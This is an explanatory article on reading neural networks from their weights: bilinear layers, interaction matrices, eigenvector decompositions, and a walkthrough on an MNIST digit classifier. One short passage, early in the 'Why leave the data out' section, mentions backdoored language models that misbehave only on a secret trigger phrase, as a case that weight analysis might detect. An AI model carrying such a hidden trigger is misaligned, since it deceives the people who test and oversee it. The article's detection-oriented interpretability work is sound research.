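# Interpreting neural networks from their weights alone

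## What it means to interpret a network from its weights

Weight-based interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by analysing its trained weights rather than its responses to inputs. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the procedures networks learn in training. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that early work in the field often studied weights, but that the focus later shifted to activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Today most researchers run a network on a large body of text or images and examine its activations. The main obstacle to reading the weights directly is the nonlinear part of an ordinary network. Since 2023 some researchers have tried to avoid this obstacle by using layers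 made only of sums and products, because one can write out what such a layer computes exactly, as a table of interactions between inputs.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs ten scores, one per digit. Each layer of the network multiplies its incoming numbers by coefficients, called weights, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights, but afterwards they stay fixed, so the same weights process every picture. The activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and they change from picture to picture.

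A stack of layers that only multiplied and added would be equivalent to a single layer, so most layers also apply a nonlinear function. In the standard design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer computes many weighted sums of its input and applies the function to each one separately. Each of these units is called a neuron. The textbook function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GeLU is a smoother alternative. Many current language models instead use a gated layer, which computes two weighted sums for each neuron, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. The common version is SwiGLU. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinear function. It computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where x is the input, W and V are two sets of weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

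Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's, while MLP layers work on each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to a token's list rather than replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream.

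Most neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing, which makes networks harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so that the features overlap. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that plays a particular role, such as marking that the text is in French. To separate the features, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the network's activations. The SAE expresses each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

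### The linear algebra

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one list of numbers, called a vector, into another by taking weighted sums. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 0) into (2, 1). This matrix multiplies some vectors by a single number. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two vectors are eigenvectors of the matrix, and the multipliers, 3 and 1, are its eigenvalues.

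The outer product of two vectors is the table of all products of their entries, so (1, 2) and (3, 4) give the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Such a table has rank one, and the rank of any matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has rank two, and its eigenvectors give two tables that sum to it. The table from (1, 1) has 1.5 in every cell, and the table from (1, −1) has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. Keeping only the larger table gives a low-rank approximation, which is simpler to describe but off by 0.5 in each cell. Much of weight-based interpretability assumes that real layers are similar, and that a few outer products approximate each weight matrix well.

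Eigenvectors behave this well for symmetric matrices, whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal. The singular value decomposition (SVD) works for any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of outer products, each with an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) responds to the input pattern (0, 1) and produces the output pattern (1, 0) with strength 2. Its only eigenvalue is zero, so looking only at eigenvalues would miss this response.

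A tensor is a table with any number of axes. A matrix has two axes, and a third-order tensor has three, like a stack of matrices. For example, stacking two 2×2 matrices gives a tensor of eight numbers. In a bilinear layer's tensor, each matrix in the stack corresponds to one output and lists how strongly each pair of inputs contributes to it.

### Why leave the data out

Running a network on a dataset reveals only the behaviour that the dataset's inputs trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of a language model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, which anyone testing the model would have to guess. *Weight Oracles* (2026) makes the general point that activation-based methods cannot detect hidden behaviours "without knowing which inputs to probe". The weights contain the mechanisms that produce the network's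 behaviour on every input, including inputs nobody has tried, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone can find those mechanisms.

Even on familiar inputs, activations give only part of the explanation. Pearce and colleagues point out that the features in an SAE's dictionary describe what is present, but not how the network formed it or what effect it has downstream. Some methods approximate the step from one layer to the next by fitting simpler functions to the activations on either side. But Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that these functions have a different mathematical form from the network's own, so it is hard to trace the explanation back to the parameters that do the computing. They say this makes it hard to work out which weights to edit for a precise change in behaviour, and to predict what the model will do on data unlike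 the data studied.

A dictionary trained on activations may pick up features of the activations that are not features of the model, according to *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the research organisation Apollo Research. These are patterns that come from the data and that the network's own computations never use. A reader's comment under the post gives an example. Suppose the data lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer simply rotates the plane. A dictionary fitted to the activations before and after the rotation will describe pieces of the curve, although nothing in the layer depends on the curve. Other commenters objected that one can test whether the model uses a feature by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. That gives some evidence, but changing a direction that is merely close to the one the model uses would also change the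 output. SAEs trained on similar datasets can also produce entirely different dictionaries, according to *From Weights to Concepts* (2026).

### Why an ordinary neuron resists reading

The weight on an input isn't enough to tell how much that input changes a neuron's output. Take a neuron with two inputs, a and b, that outputs ReLU(a − b). The weight on a is 1, but for some values of b, raising a by one raises the output by less than one or not at all. The table shows what happens when a goes from 0 to 1.

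| b | Output at a = 0 | Output at a = 1 | Effect of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on a is the same in every row, and yet the effect of a runs from one to nothing depending on b.

Listing pairs of inputs instead of single ones does not solve the problem, because a third input can change whether two inputs interact. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − b + c), with every input either 0 or 1. When c is 0, switching b on lowers the output by 1 if a is on and does nothing if a is off, so a and b interact. When c is 1, switching b on lowers the output by 1 whether a is on or off, so they do not interact. In a layer with thousands of inputs, the size of any contribution can depend on all the other inputs.

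Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes explaining a ReLU layer as circular. One can think of a ReLU as multiplying each weighted sum by either 1 or 0, so an explanation of the layer would have to say when the multiplier is 1. In general, the only way to know is to compute the weighted sum for a given input and check its sign, which is the same as running the layer. A bilinear layer avoids this circularity because the multiplier is itself a weighted sum of the inputs. For instance, the neuron (a + 2b)(3a − b) multiplies out to 3a² + 5ab − 2b². The effect of a still depends on b, since raising a from 0 to 1 adds 3 + 5b, but the coefficient 5 is the same for every input. With more inputs, each pair still has its own fixed coefficient. Most methods for bilinear networks rely on a table of these coefficients, called the interaction matrix. Sharkey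 calls a ReLU layer "fully nonlinear" and a bilinear layer only "additively pairwise nonlinear".

### Ignoring the nonlinearity, avoiding it, replacing it

Two earlier attempts to read weights had run into this obstacle before Sharkey's proposal. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They compared the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions, and were surprised that people seldom looked at weights beyond the first layer. First-layer weights are easy to display because each attaches to a colour in the image, but a deeper weight connects two neurons and means nothing until one knows what each neuron responds to. They therefore labelled every neuron with a generated image of what excites it. With these labels, the weights of a car-detecting neuron showed that it responds to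 windows above wheels.

To study the connections between neurons several layers apart, they multiplied the weight matrices in between and mostly ignored the nonlinearities. This often revealed a simpler structure, but it failed for boundary detectors, which are neurons that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A neuron two layers earlier that responds to fine texture excites such a detector in some contexts and inhibits it in others. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the two neurons appear unconnected.

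For transformers, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues avoided the problem in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by studying small models with attention layers and no MLPs. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives a "virtual weight", the direct linear effect of the first on the second. They split each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) into two matrices. One determines which earlier token the head attends to, and the other determines what it copies from that token. Multiplying these matrices by the weights that connect the residual stream to the vocabulary gives tables over pairs of tokens. A model with one attention layer was a collection of word-pair statistics and rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is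 B, C is more likely to come next". In models with two layers, heads combined to form what the paper calls induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their analysis, although these hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The GeLU inside each MLP layer prevents its weight matrices from being multiplied together, as they were for attention. Elhage and colleagues called this omission a major weakness of their work and said that the clearest way forward would need individually interpretable neurons, which they had had little success finding.

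Sharkey proposed replacing the MLP with a bilinear layer, which a third-order tensor describes exactly. The tensor's entry for output i and inputs j and k is the product of two weights, W_ij V_ik. With this change, the expansion of Elhage and colleagues covers a whole one-layer transformer, including the bilinear layer. The new terms are separated by whether each side of the product comes from tokens directly or through attention. The formula still contains one nonlinearity, the softmax that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to one. Sharkey left the expansion of deeper transformers to the reader.

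The note contains no experiments. Its argument that using bilinear layers would sacrifice little performance rests on earlier tests by Noam Shazeer. In language models of about 120 million parameters, he found that bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GeLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks and decomposed their weights.

### Three meanings of "from the weights alone"

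One commenter on the Apollo post argued that a person who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, but not what A and B are, would still know nothing about how safe it is. This is a sound objection to working without data, and it matters more for some networks than for others. In a digit classifier, the inputs are pixels and the outputs are labelled scores, so the meaning of both is already known. That isn't true of the inputs and outputs in the middle of a language model, and researchers usually use data to find out what they mean. For this reason, the phrase "from the weights alone" covers three different claims.

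In the strongest sense, interpreting a network from its weights means that the analysis is *data-free*, using no example inputs at any stage. For example, Pearce and colleagues took the output direction for a digit's score, computed the interaction matrix from the weights, and displayed its main eigenvectors as images. They also describe a version that applies an SVD to the whole tensor when no output direction is known in advance. *From Weights to Concepts* attempts a data-free interpretation of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The strictest setting is probably that of *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), where a language model is given another network's weights as text and cannot run the network at all. A data-free analysis can still depend on outside knowledge, since recognising the top stroke of a 5 in an eigenvector requires knowing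 what a 5 looks like.

A weaker claim is that the reading is *feature-anchored*, meaning that researchers find features with data, typically by training SAEs, and then use the weights to work out how the features connect. Pearce and colleagues switched to this procedure for language models, and list the dependence on a dataset among their limitations. The connections come from the weights, but any feature missing from the dictionary will also be missing from the explanation. Even with a good dictionary, some connections can be meaningless. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which studied the weights between such features, reports one feature that had a strong and genuine link to an earlier feature, while the tokens most strongly tied to it by weight ("Penh", "Gaulle", "Permanente") were essentially random. The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues also belongs here, though it fits less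 neatly. It splits the weight matrices themselves into simple parts, but it chooses the split by checking which parts the model needs on each piece of data.

Finally, a reading is *data-tested* if the researcher forms a hypothesis from the weights and then runs the network to check it. Data-free and feature-anchored readings can both be data-tested, because the test comes after the hypothesis. Pearce and colleagues built patterns that make a digit classifier err when added to an image. They did so without running the network, then measured how far its accuracy fell on real images. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores feature-anchored weights by how the model's error changes when they are removed. A data-free reading remains data-free after such a test unless the researcher uses the test data to decide which output or eigenvector to present.

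A test also confirms only what it measures. Elhage and colleagues ran their induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that ordinary statistics of language could not help, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. They later found a bug in the code that used the weights to compute how strongly the heads feed into one another. The corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The random-token test was still right about what the induction heads do, but it had not tested which earlier heads they depend on.

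## How to turn a bilinear layer into eigenvectors

Each output of a bilinear layer depends on products of the entries of W and V, so neither matrix means much on its own. Pearce and colleagues therefore rewrite the layer, one output at a time, as a weighted sum of squares. Each square measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and the patterns don't interact. The rewriting is exact and uses only the weights. Berkes and Wiskott used the same algebra earlier in neuroscience, in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* (2006). They applied it to quadratic functions trained on image sequences, which served as models of cells in the visual cortex.

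### The procedure

Suppose the layer has input x, weight matrices W and V, and a third matrix P that combines the neurons into the layer's outputs. Let l and r be the rows of W and V that belong to one neuron. The neuron computes the product of two dot products, (lᵀx)(rᵀx). This equals xᵀ(l rᵀ)x, where l rᵀ is the outer product of the two rows, a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the coefficient of x_j x_k. Stacking these matrices for all neurons gives the bilinear tensor, the third-order tensor in Sharkey's note.

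1. Choose an output direction u. To explain the score for the digit 5, for example, u is 1 for that score and 0 for the other nine.
2. Work out how strongly each neuron feeds into u, which is the neuron's entry in Pᵀu. Multiply each neuron's outer product by this number and add up the results. Call the sum M.
3. Average M with its mirror image: Q = ½(M + Mᵀ). This is the interaction matrix, and the output along u is xᵀQx.
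4. Find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of Q, each of length one, and their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …
5. Since Q is the sum of the tables λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, rewrite the output as λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …
6. Rank the terms by the size of the eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, and drop the small ones.

Only the last step, dropping eigenvalues, loses information. Among all tables of a given rank, the one that keeps the eigenvalues largest in absolute value is the closest to Q. If no dropped eigenvalue exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, the output changes by at most 0.01 times the squared length of the input.

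An eigenvalue doesn't measure how often real inputs match its pattern, so an earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), also ranked the terms by their average size over a set of images. This second ranking requires data, unlike the ranking by eigenvalue, and it favoured patterns that look like complete digits. Its top term often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue as well.

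### Why only the symmetric part matters

Step 3 discards the antisymmetric part of M without changing the output. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(M − Mᵀ). In A, the entry for inputs j and k is minus the entry for k and j. Both entries multiply x_j x_k, so they cancel, and the diagonal entries are zero. Equivalently, xᵀAx is a single number, so it equals its transpose, xᵀAᵀx. Because Aᵀ = −A, this is −xᵀAx, so xᵀAx must be zero.

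Q depends only on the function the layer computes. Swapping W and V, for instance, usually changes M but leaves the output and Q unchanged. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that two bilinear layers with different weights but the same symmetric tensor compute the same polynomial. The converse also holds, because each polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor. They conclude that comparing the weights of two layers makes sense only after symmetrizing.

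Each diagonal entry of Q is the coefficient of a squared input, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of a product of two different inputs, since each product appears twice in the matrix. The interaction matrix for the earlier example, 3a² + 5ab − 2b², has rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2).

This table is enough to explain a layer with two inputs. But an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 307,720 distinct pairs of pixels (counting each pixel with itself), too many to look through. Berkes and Wiskott displayed single rows of such a table as small images, each showing how one pixel interacts with all the others. For one of their functions, the rows looked like a four-leaf clover centred on the pixel, with one pair of opposite leaves positive and the other negative. This suggested that the function responds to stripes in one orientation and is suppressed by stripes at right angles to them.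 But this method still produces one image for every pixel. Eigenvectors give a shorter list. Because Q is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real numbers and its eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other.

### Two neurons by hand

The first example is a neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), so l = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1). Their outer product M has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). The off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, average to zero, so Q has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The output is therefore x₁² − x₂². For the input (3, 1), the neuron gives 4 × 2 = 8, and x₁² − x₂² gives 9 − 1 = 8.

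Leaving out step 3 would have hidden all of this, since both eigenvalues of M are zero.

The second neuron computes x₁x₂, with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1). Here M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvalues are ½, for the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, for (1, −1)/√2. Putting these into step 5 gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Sum |
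|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

When each input is 0 or 1, the neuron is an AND gate. It needs both eigenvectors, because without the negative term it would also respond when only one input is 1. So a negative eigenvalue doesn't necessarily mean that its eigenvector is evidence against the output. The eigenvector may only cancel an unwanted response from a positive one, in which case looking at the positive eigenvectors alone would be misleading.

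Real outputs combine many neurons. Suppose the two neurons above sit in one layer, and an output is 3 times the first plus 8 times the second. Then Q has rows (3, 4) and (4, −3). Its eigenvalues are 5 and −5, with eigenvectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, so the output is (2x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − 2x₂)². For the input (3, 1), this gives 49 − 1 = 48, which matches 3 × 8 + 8 × 3. Neither vector is an eigenvector of either neuron's own matrix, so the method describes the output without identifying the individual neurons that contribute to it.

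### What the square implies

Any single bilinear neuron is a difference of two squares:

(lᵀx)(rᵀx) = ¼((l + r)ᵀx)² − ¼((l − r)ᵀx)².

Its interaction matrix therefore has rank at most two, as Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) also note in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. If l and r are not parallel, the matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

If the two branches are equal, with l = r = a, the neuron computes (aᵀx)², which is the squared activation, the simplest nonlinear polynomial activation. The neuron's table, a aᵀ, is already symmetric and has rank one, so its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is a, scaled to length one. The same procedure works for a layer of these neurons. Because every bilinear neuron is a difference of two squares, a squared layer with twice as many neurons can compute anything a bilinear layer can.

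Since (vᵀx)² is the same for v and −v, the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Software may return either one, so comparisons of eigenvectors between two training runs have to allow for a flip. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues choose the sign that makes the positive regions of the picture resemble the images that match it best. The sign of the eigenvalue does matter, because a term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output and a term with a negative one can only lower it.

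Squaring also removes the sign of the match. For the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a squared match of ½, but (1, 1) gives zero. Similarly, an image gives a large response when its bright pixels are in either the eigenvector's positive regions or its negative regions, but the two cancel when both are bright. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Eigenvector plots are easy to misread because in a plot of ordinary linear weights, one colour means evidence for the output and the other evidence against it. The two colours in an eigenvector plot instead mark alternatives that both count in the same direction.

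Dooms and colleagues describe the same behaviour geometrically in their work on autoencoders. A single squared term depends only on the input's distance from the plane perpendicular to v, so inputs with the same response lie on two parallel planes, one on each side. Adding a second positive term turns these surfaces into ellipses (or ellipsoids, in more dimensions), while subtracting one turns them into hyperbolas. Because every term is squared, a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

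### Adding biases

Biases remove this restriction. With a constant on each branch, a neuron computes

(lᵀx + b)(rᵀx + c) = (lᵀx)(rᵀx) + c(lᵀx) + b(rᵀx) + bc.

In an ordinary layer a bias only shifts a weighted sum, but here it produces both a linear term and a constant.

To keep everything in one table, one adds a constant input of 1 in front of x and attaches each bias to its own row of weights. (The formula printed by Pearce and colleagues attaches the second bias to both matrices, which is a slip.) The neuron (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2), for example, multiplies out to x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2, and its interaction matrix is:

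| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| **x₁** | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **x₂** | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The corner of the larger table holds the constant. The rest of the first row and column holds the linear terms, with half of each in the row and half in the column. The remaining block is the table of the neuron without biases. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout in every layer, because stacked layers could otherwise produce only terms of the highest degree. Each eigenvector of the larger table has an extra entry v₀ for the constant, and its term becomes λ(v₀ + vᵀx)². This term is symmetric around a plane shifted from the origin, so x and −x can give different outputs.

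Berkes and Wiskott instead keep the linear term separate, which makes its influence easier to measure. The linear term dominates for short input vectors and the quadratic term for long ones. They compared the two on 90,000 test inputs, and the quadratic term was larger on average in 46 of their 50 functions. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere, and that one may analyse the quadratic term alone only after showing that the linear term is small.

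Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance. The exception was a toy task in which the network had to compare a similarity score with a threshold, where biases helped a great deal. They also report that training often makes poor use of biases, producing quadratic patterns where a learned constant would be simpler.

### Choosing what to explain

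The procedure explains whichever direction u it starts from, and u doesn't have to be a single output. Sums and differences of symmetric tables are also symmetric, so Pearce, Dooms and colleagues suggest in *Weight-based interpretability* that subtracting one output's table from another's can explain what separates the two outputs. *Weight-based Decomposition* uses a difference like this in a small language model trained on children's stories. The eigenvectors for the word "swim" mostly captured grammar that would suit any verb. Subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", gave patterns closer to swimming, including one that responds to aquatic animals.

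In the middle of a network, the outputs often have no known meaning. If we have dictionaries of features for both the input and the output of the layer, we can skip the eigenvectors and compute the interactions between features directly. We use an output feature as u and write the input as a sum of input features, each multiplied by its activation. The interaction strength between two input features f and g is then fᵀQg. In the combined example above, the input (3, 1) is 2 times the feature (1, 1) plus 1 times the feature (1, −1). The first feature interacts with itself at strength 8, the second with itself at −8, and the two with each other at 6, which counts twice. The output is 8 × 4 − 8 × 1 + 2 × 6 × 2 = 48, as before.

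Only pairs of active features contribute, so a sparse dictionary leaves few terms on any one input. But the full table is large. A dictionary of 2,048 features gives about 2.1 million distinct pairs for each output feature. The calculation is exact only for the part of the input that the dictionary reconstructs. If the dictionaries come from SAEs, u is the direction the output SAE's encoder uses to detect the feature, and the encoder then applies its nonlinearity to the result.

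When neither input nor output features are available, Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD) to find output directions from the weights alone. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into a row and stack the rows into one matrix. The SVD of this matrix gives a set of output directions, each paired with a row and a strength. Reshaping that row into a square gives a symmetric interaction matrix, which can be decomposed into eigenvectors as usual.

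Suppose a layer has two outputs, 3(x₁² − x₂²) and 4(x₁² − x₂²). Flattening each output's matrix into a row gives (3, 0, 0, −3) and (4, 0, 0, −4). The SVD finds a single output direction, (0.6, 0.8), because both outputs are multiples of the same function. On a digit classifier, where the ten scores already have names, the method's results were no easier to interpret than those from decomposing each score. Its leading direction did roughly separate digits with a strong vertical line from those with a horizontal one. Pearce and colleagues expect the method to be more useful, but to require more computation, when a model has many outputs.

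### Where eigenvectors can mislead

The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix must be perpendicular, but the patterns a network learns need not be. Suppose a layer has two squared neurons, one that detects the pattern (1, 0) and another that detects the similar pattern (0.8, 0.6), and an output adds them up. One eigenvector points along the average of the two patterns, (3, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and the other points along their difference, (1, −3), with eigenvalue 0.2. A researcher who dropped the smaller term would conclude that the output depends on a single pattern that neither neuron detects. Pearce and colleagues expect this problem to be worst when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest decomposing the bilinear tensor into a sparse dictionary instead, since dictionary entries need not be perpendicular.

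A related problem is that the same function can be written as different sums of squares. For example, 4x₁² + x₂² is also ½(2x₁ + x₂)² + ½(2x₁ − x₂)². Berkes and Wiskott show that one can rotate all the positive terms among themselves, and all the negative ones, without changing the output. When they applied random rotations to one of their functions, the resulting patterns had less structure than the eigenvectors, although the orientation and spacing of the stripes were still recognisable. That is some evidence in favour of eigenvectors. But mathematically, eigenvectors are special only because they are perpendicular, which depends on the units of the inputs, and the activations inside a network may not share a natural scale as pixels do.

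Berkes and Wiskott conclude that only the eigenvectors with the largest positive and the most negative eigenvalues should be read directly as patterns. The first eigenvector is the input of length one that gives the largest quadratic response. The second is the best input only among those perpendicular to the first, so it may not resemble a recognizable pattern. They recommend adding a little of it to the first and seeing how the pattern changes. In an earlier study, a researcher had found the third eigenvector of a function hard to interpret because it showed stripes at a slightly different angle from the first two. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that this may simply mean the function's output changes little under small rotations. Pearce and colleagues are less cautious and interpret several eigenvectors per digit as separate features. Each eigenvector's term is an exact contribution to the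 output, but the network does not necessarily detect its pattern separately.

Learned dictionaries give a similar result. Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders, whose features are themselves quadratic, on the activations of a language model. Between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity, individual features agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, while the overall space the features covered agreed by more than 90 per cent when the sparsity levels were similar. These features are not eigenvectors of a layer's weights, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the space covered by a set of patterns is more reliable than any single pattern in it.

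Eigenvectors for different outputs can overlap because each output has its own interaction matrix. In the examples above, (1, 0) is an eigenvector for the first neuron and (2, 1)/√5 is one for the combined output. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.89, so an input built to match one will also excite the other. To trigger one eigenvector of a digit classifier without the rest, Pearce and colleagues used the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. It gives an input pattern whose match is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a selected set. For the patterns (1, 0) and (2, 1), the input that triggers only the first is (1, −2), which resembles neither. The method doesn't control eigenvectors outside the selected set. For example, (1, −2) also strongly excites (0, 1), the first neuron's negative eigenvector.

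Finally, an eigenvector may have more than one meaning, because its positive and negative regions both count as matches and can hold unrelated patterns. *Weight-based Decomposition* shows one for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts contain strokes with different slants. The paper predicts more of this when inputs are sparse, as they are in language models. It argues that if every handwritten digit filled only one quarter of the image, each eigenvector would probably contain a separate pattern for each quarter. The patterns would never appear together, so the layer would not need separate eigenvectors for them.

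## Reading a handwritten-digit classifier step by step

Pearce and colleagues first tried the eigenvector method on classifiers of small images, whose inputs and outputs have known meanings. The handwritten digits came from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 greyscale training images and 10,000 test images. They also used Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. Their classifier has fewer than a million weights, so the experiment could be repeated on an ordinary computer.

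### The model and its training

An embedding matrix E turns the 784 pixels of an image (28 by 28) into 512 numbers. The bilinear layer's matrices, W and V, are both 512 × 512. The classification head, which corresponds to P in the earlier procedure, combines the 512 products into ten scores. The model has no biases and no other nonlinearity, so each score is a sum of products of two pixels.

| Setting | Value |
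|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.001, falling along a cosine curve |
| Batch size | 2,048 images |
| Weight decay | 1.0 |
| Input noise | 0.5 |
| Passes through the training set (epochs) | 20 to 100 |

AdamW is a common method for adjusting weights. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and input noise adds a new random number to every pixel each time the model processes an image. Pearce and colleagues report a "norm" of 0.5 for the noise and about 0.3 for an average digit. These are probably amounts per pixel, because the ordinary length of an MNIST image, as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, is about 9. If so, repeating the experiment means adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pixel. That is a lot of noise, although they report that a digit is still discernible at twice this level.

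### From a score to a picture

To read the score for the digit 5:

1. Build the interaction matrix Q as before, using the head's row for 5 as the strengths of the 512 neurons, and compute its 512 eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
2. Turn each eigenvector v into an image by computing Eᵀv. This works because the match between v and an embedded image, vᵀ(Ex), equals (Eᵀv)ᵀx, the match between Eᵀv and the pixels.
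3. Plot the images with positive values in blue and negative ones in red, starting with the eigenvalues furthest from zero.

The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one as lists of 512 numbers, but the images from step 2 may lack either property, which can affect the ranking. Suppose the embedding triples the first pixel and leaves the second unchanged, and the layer computes h₁² + 2h₂² from the embedded image h. The second eigenvector has the larger eigenvalue, but in terms of pixels the output is 9x₁² + 2x₂², so the first pixel matters more. Decomposing EᵀQE, the interaction matrix for the pixels themselves, would avoid this problem. Both decompositions describe the same function exactly, but they can give different images in a different order.

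### What the pictures show

Most of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 are close to zero. The first two positive eigenvectors both show the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, at slightly different positions, and the next two show the bottom part of the digit. Pearce and colleagues compare the first two to Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to a line or edge at one place and angle. Berkes and Wiskott's warning about reading eigenvectors one by one applies here, because a single detector that tolerates small shifts of the stroke could produce the same pair.

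The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret. They mostly show strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve in the top right. The first negative eigenvector for the digit 4 is clearer, because adding its pattern to a 4 would probably turn it into a 9. Pearce and colleagues print the leading eigenvalues for four digits, and for each digit the largest negative eigenvalue is further from zero than the largest positive one.

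| Digit | Largest positive eigenvalue | Largest negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.17 |

Some of these negative eigenvectors probably cancel unwanted responses, as in the AND gate. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so they expect the two responses to cancel on a 4.

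On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors mark edges instead of whole garments. The one for trousers marks the gap between the legs, and those for pullovers and coats are concentrated around the neck and sleeves. A pattern with a positive strip next to a negative one can detect an edge. When plain fabric covers both strips, their contributions cancel, but when the garment ends between them, the squared match is large, whichever side the fabric is on.

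### How many patterns matter, and whether they recur

Ten digits with 512 eigenvectors each make 5,120 pictures, so the method is practical only if most of them can be ignored. One can test this by keeping only the few eigenvectors per digit with the largest eigenvalues, recomputing the scores, and measuring accuracy on the test images. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues did this with a model 300 numbers wide. Accuracy fell by less than 1% when they kept ten eigenvectors per digit, and the loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more.

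For the later models, Pearce and colleagues put the accuracy loss from keeping only a handful at 0.01%, which would be a single test image. But their plot of the losses goes no lower than 0.1%, so the earlier figure is safer to rely on. Accuracy can also stay high when the scores change a good deal, because a reduced model is right whenever the correct digit still has the highest score.

They also tested whether training from different random weights produces the same patterns. They trained five models at each of six widths, from 30 to 1,000, and compared eigenvectors of the same rank between models of the same width. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, generally higher in wider models. Comparing by rank is a strict test because when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small difference in the weights can swap or blend their eigenvectors, even if both models have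 learned the same thing.

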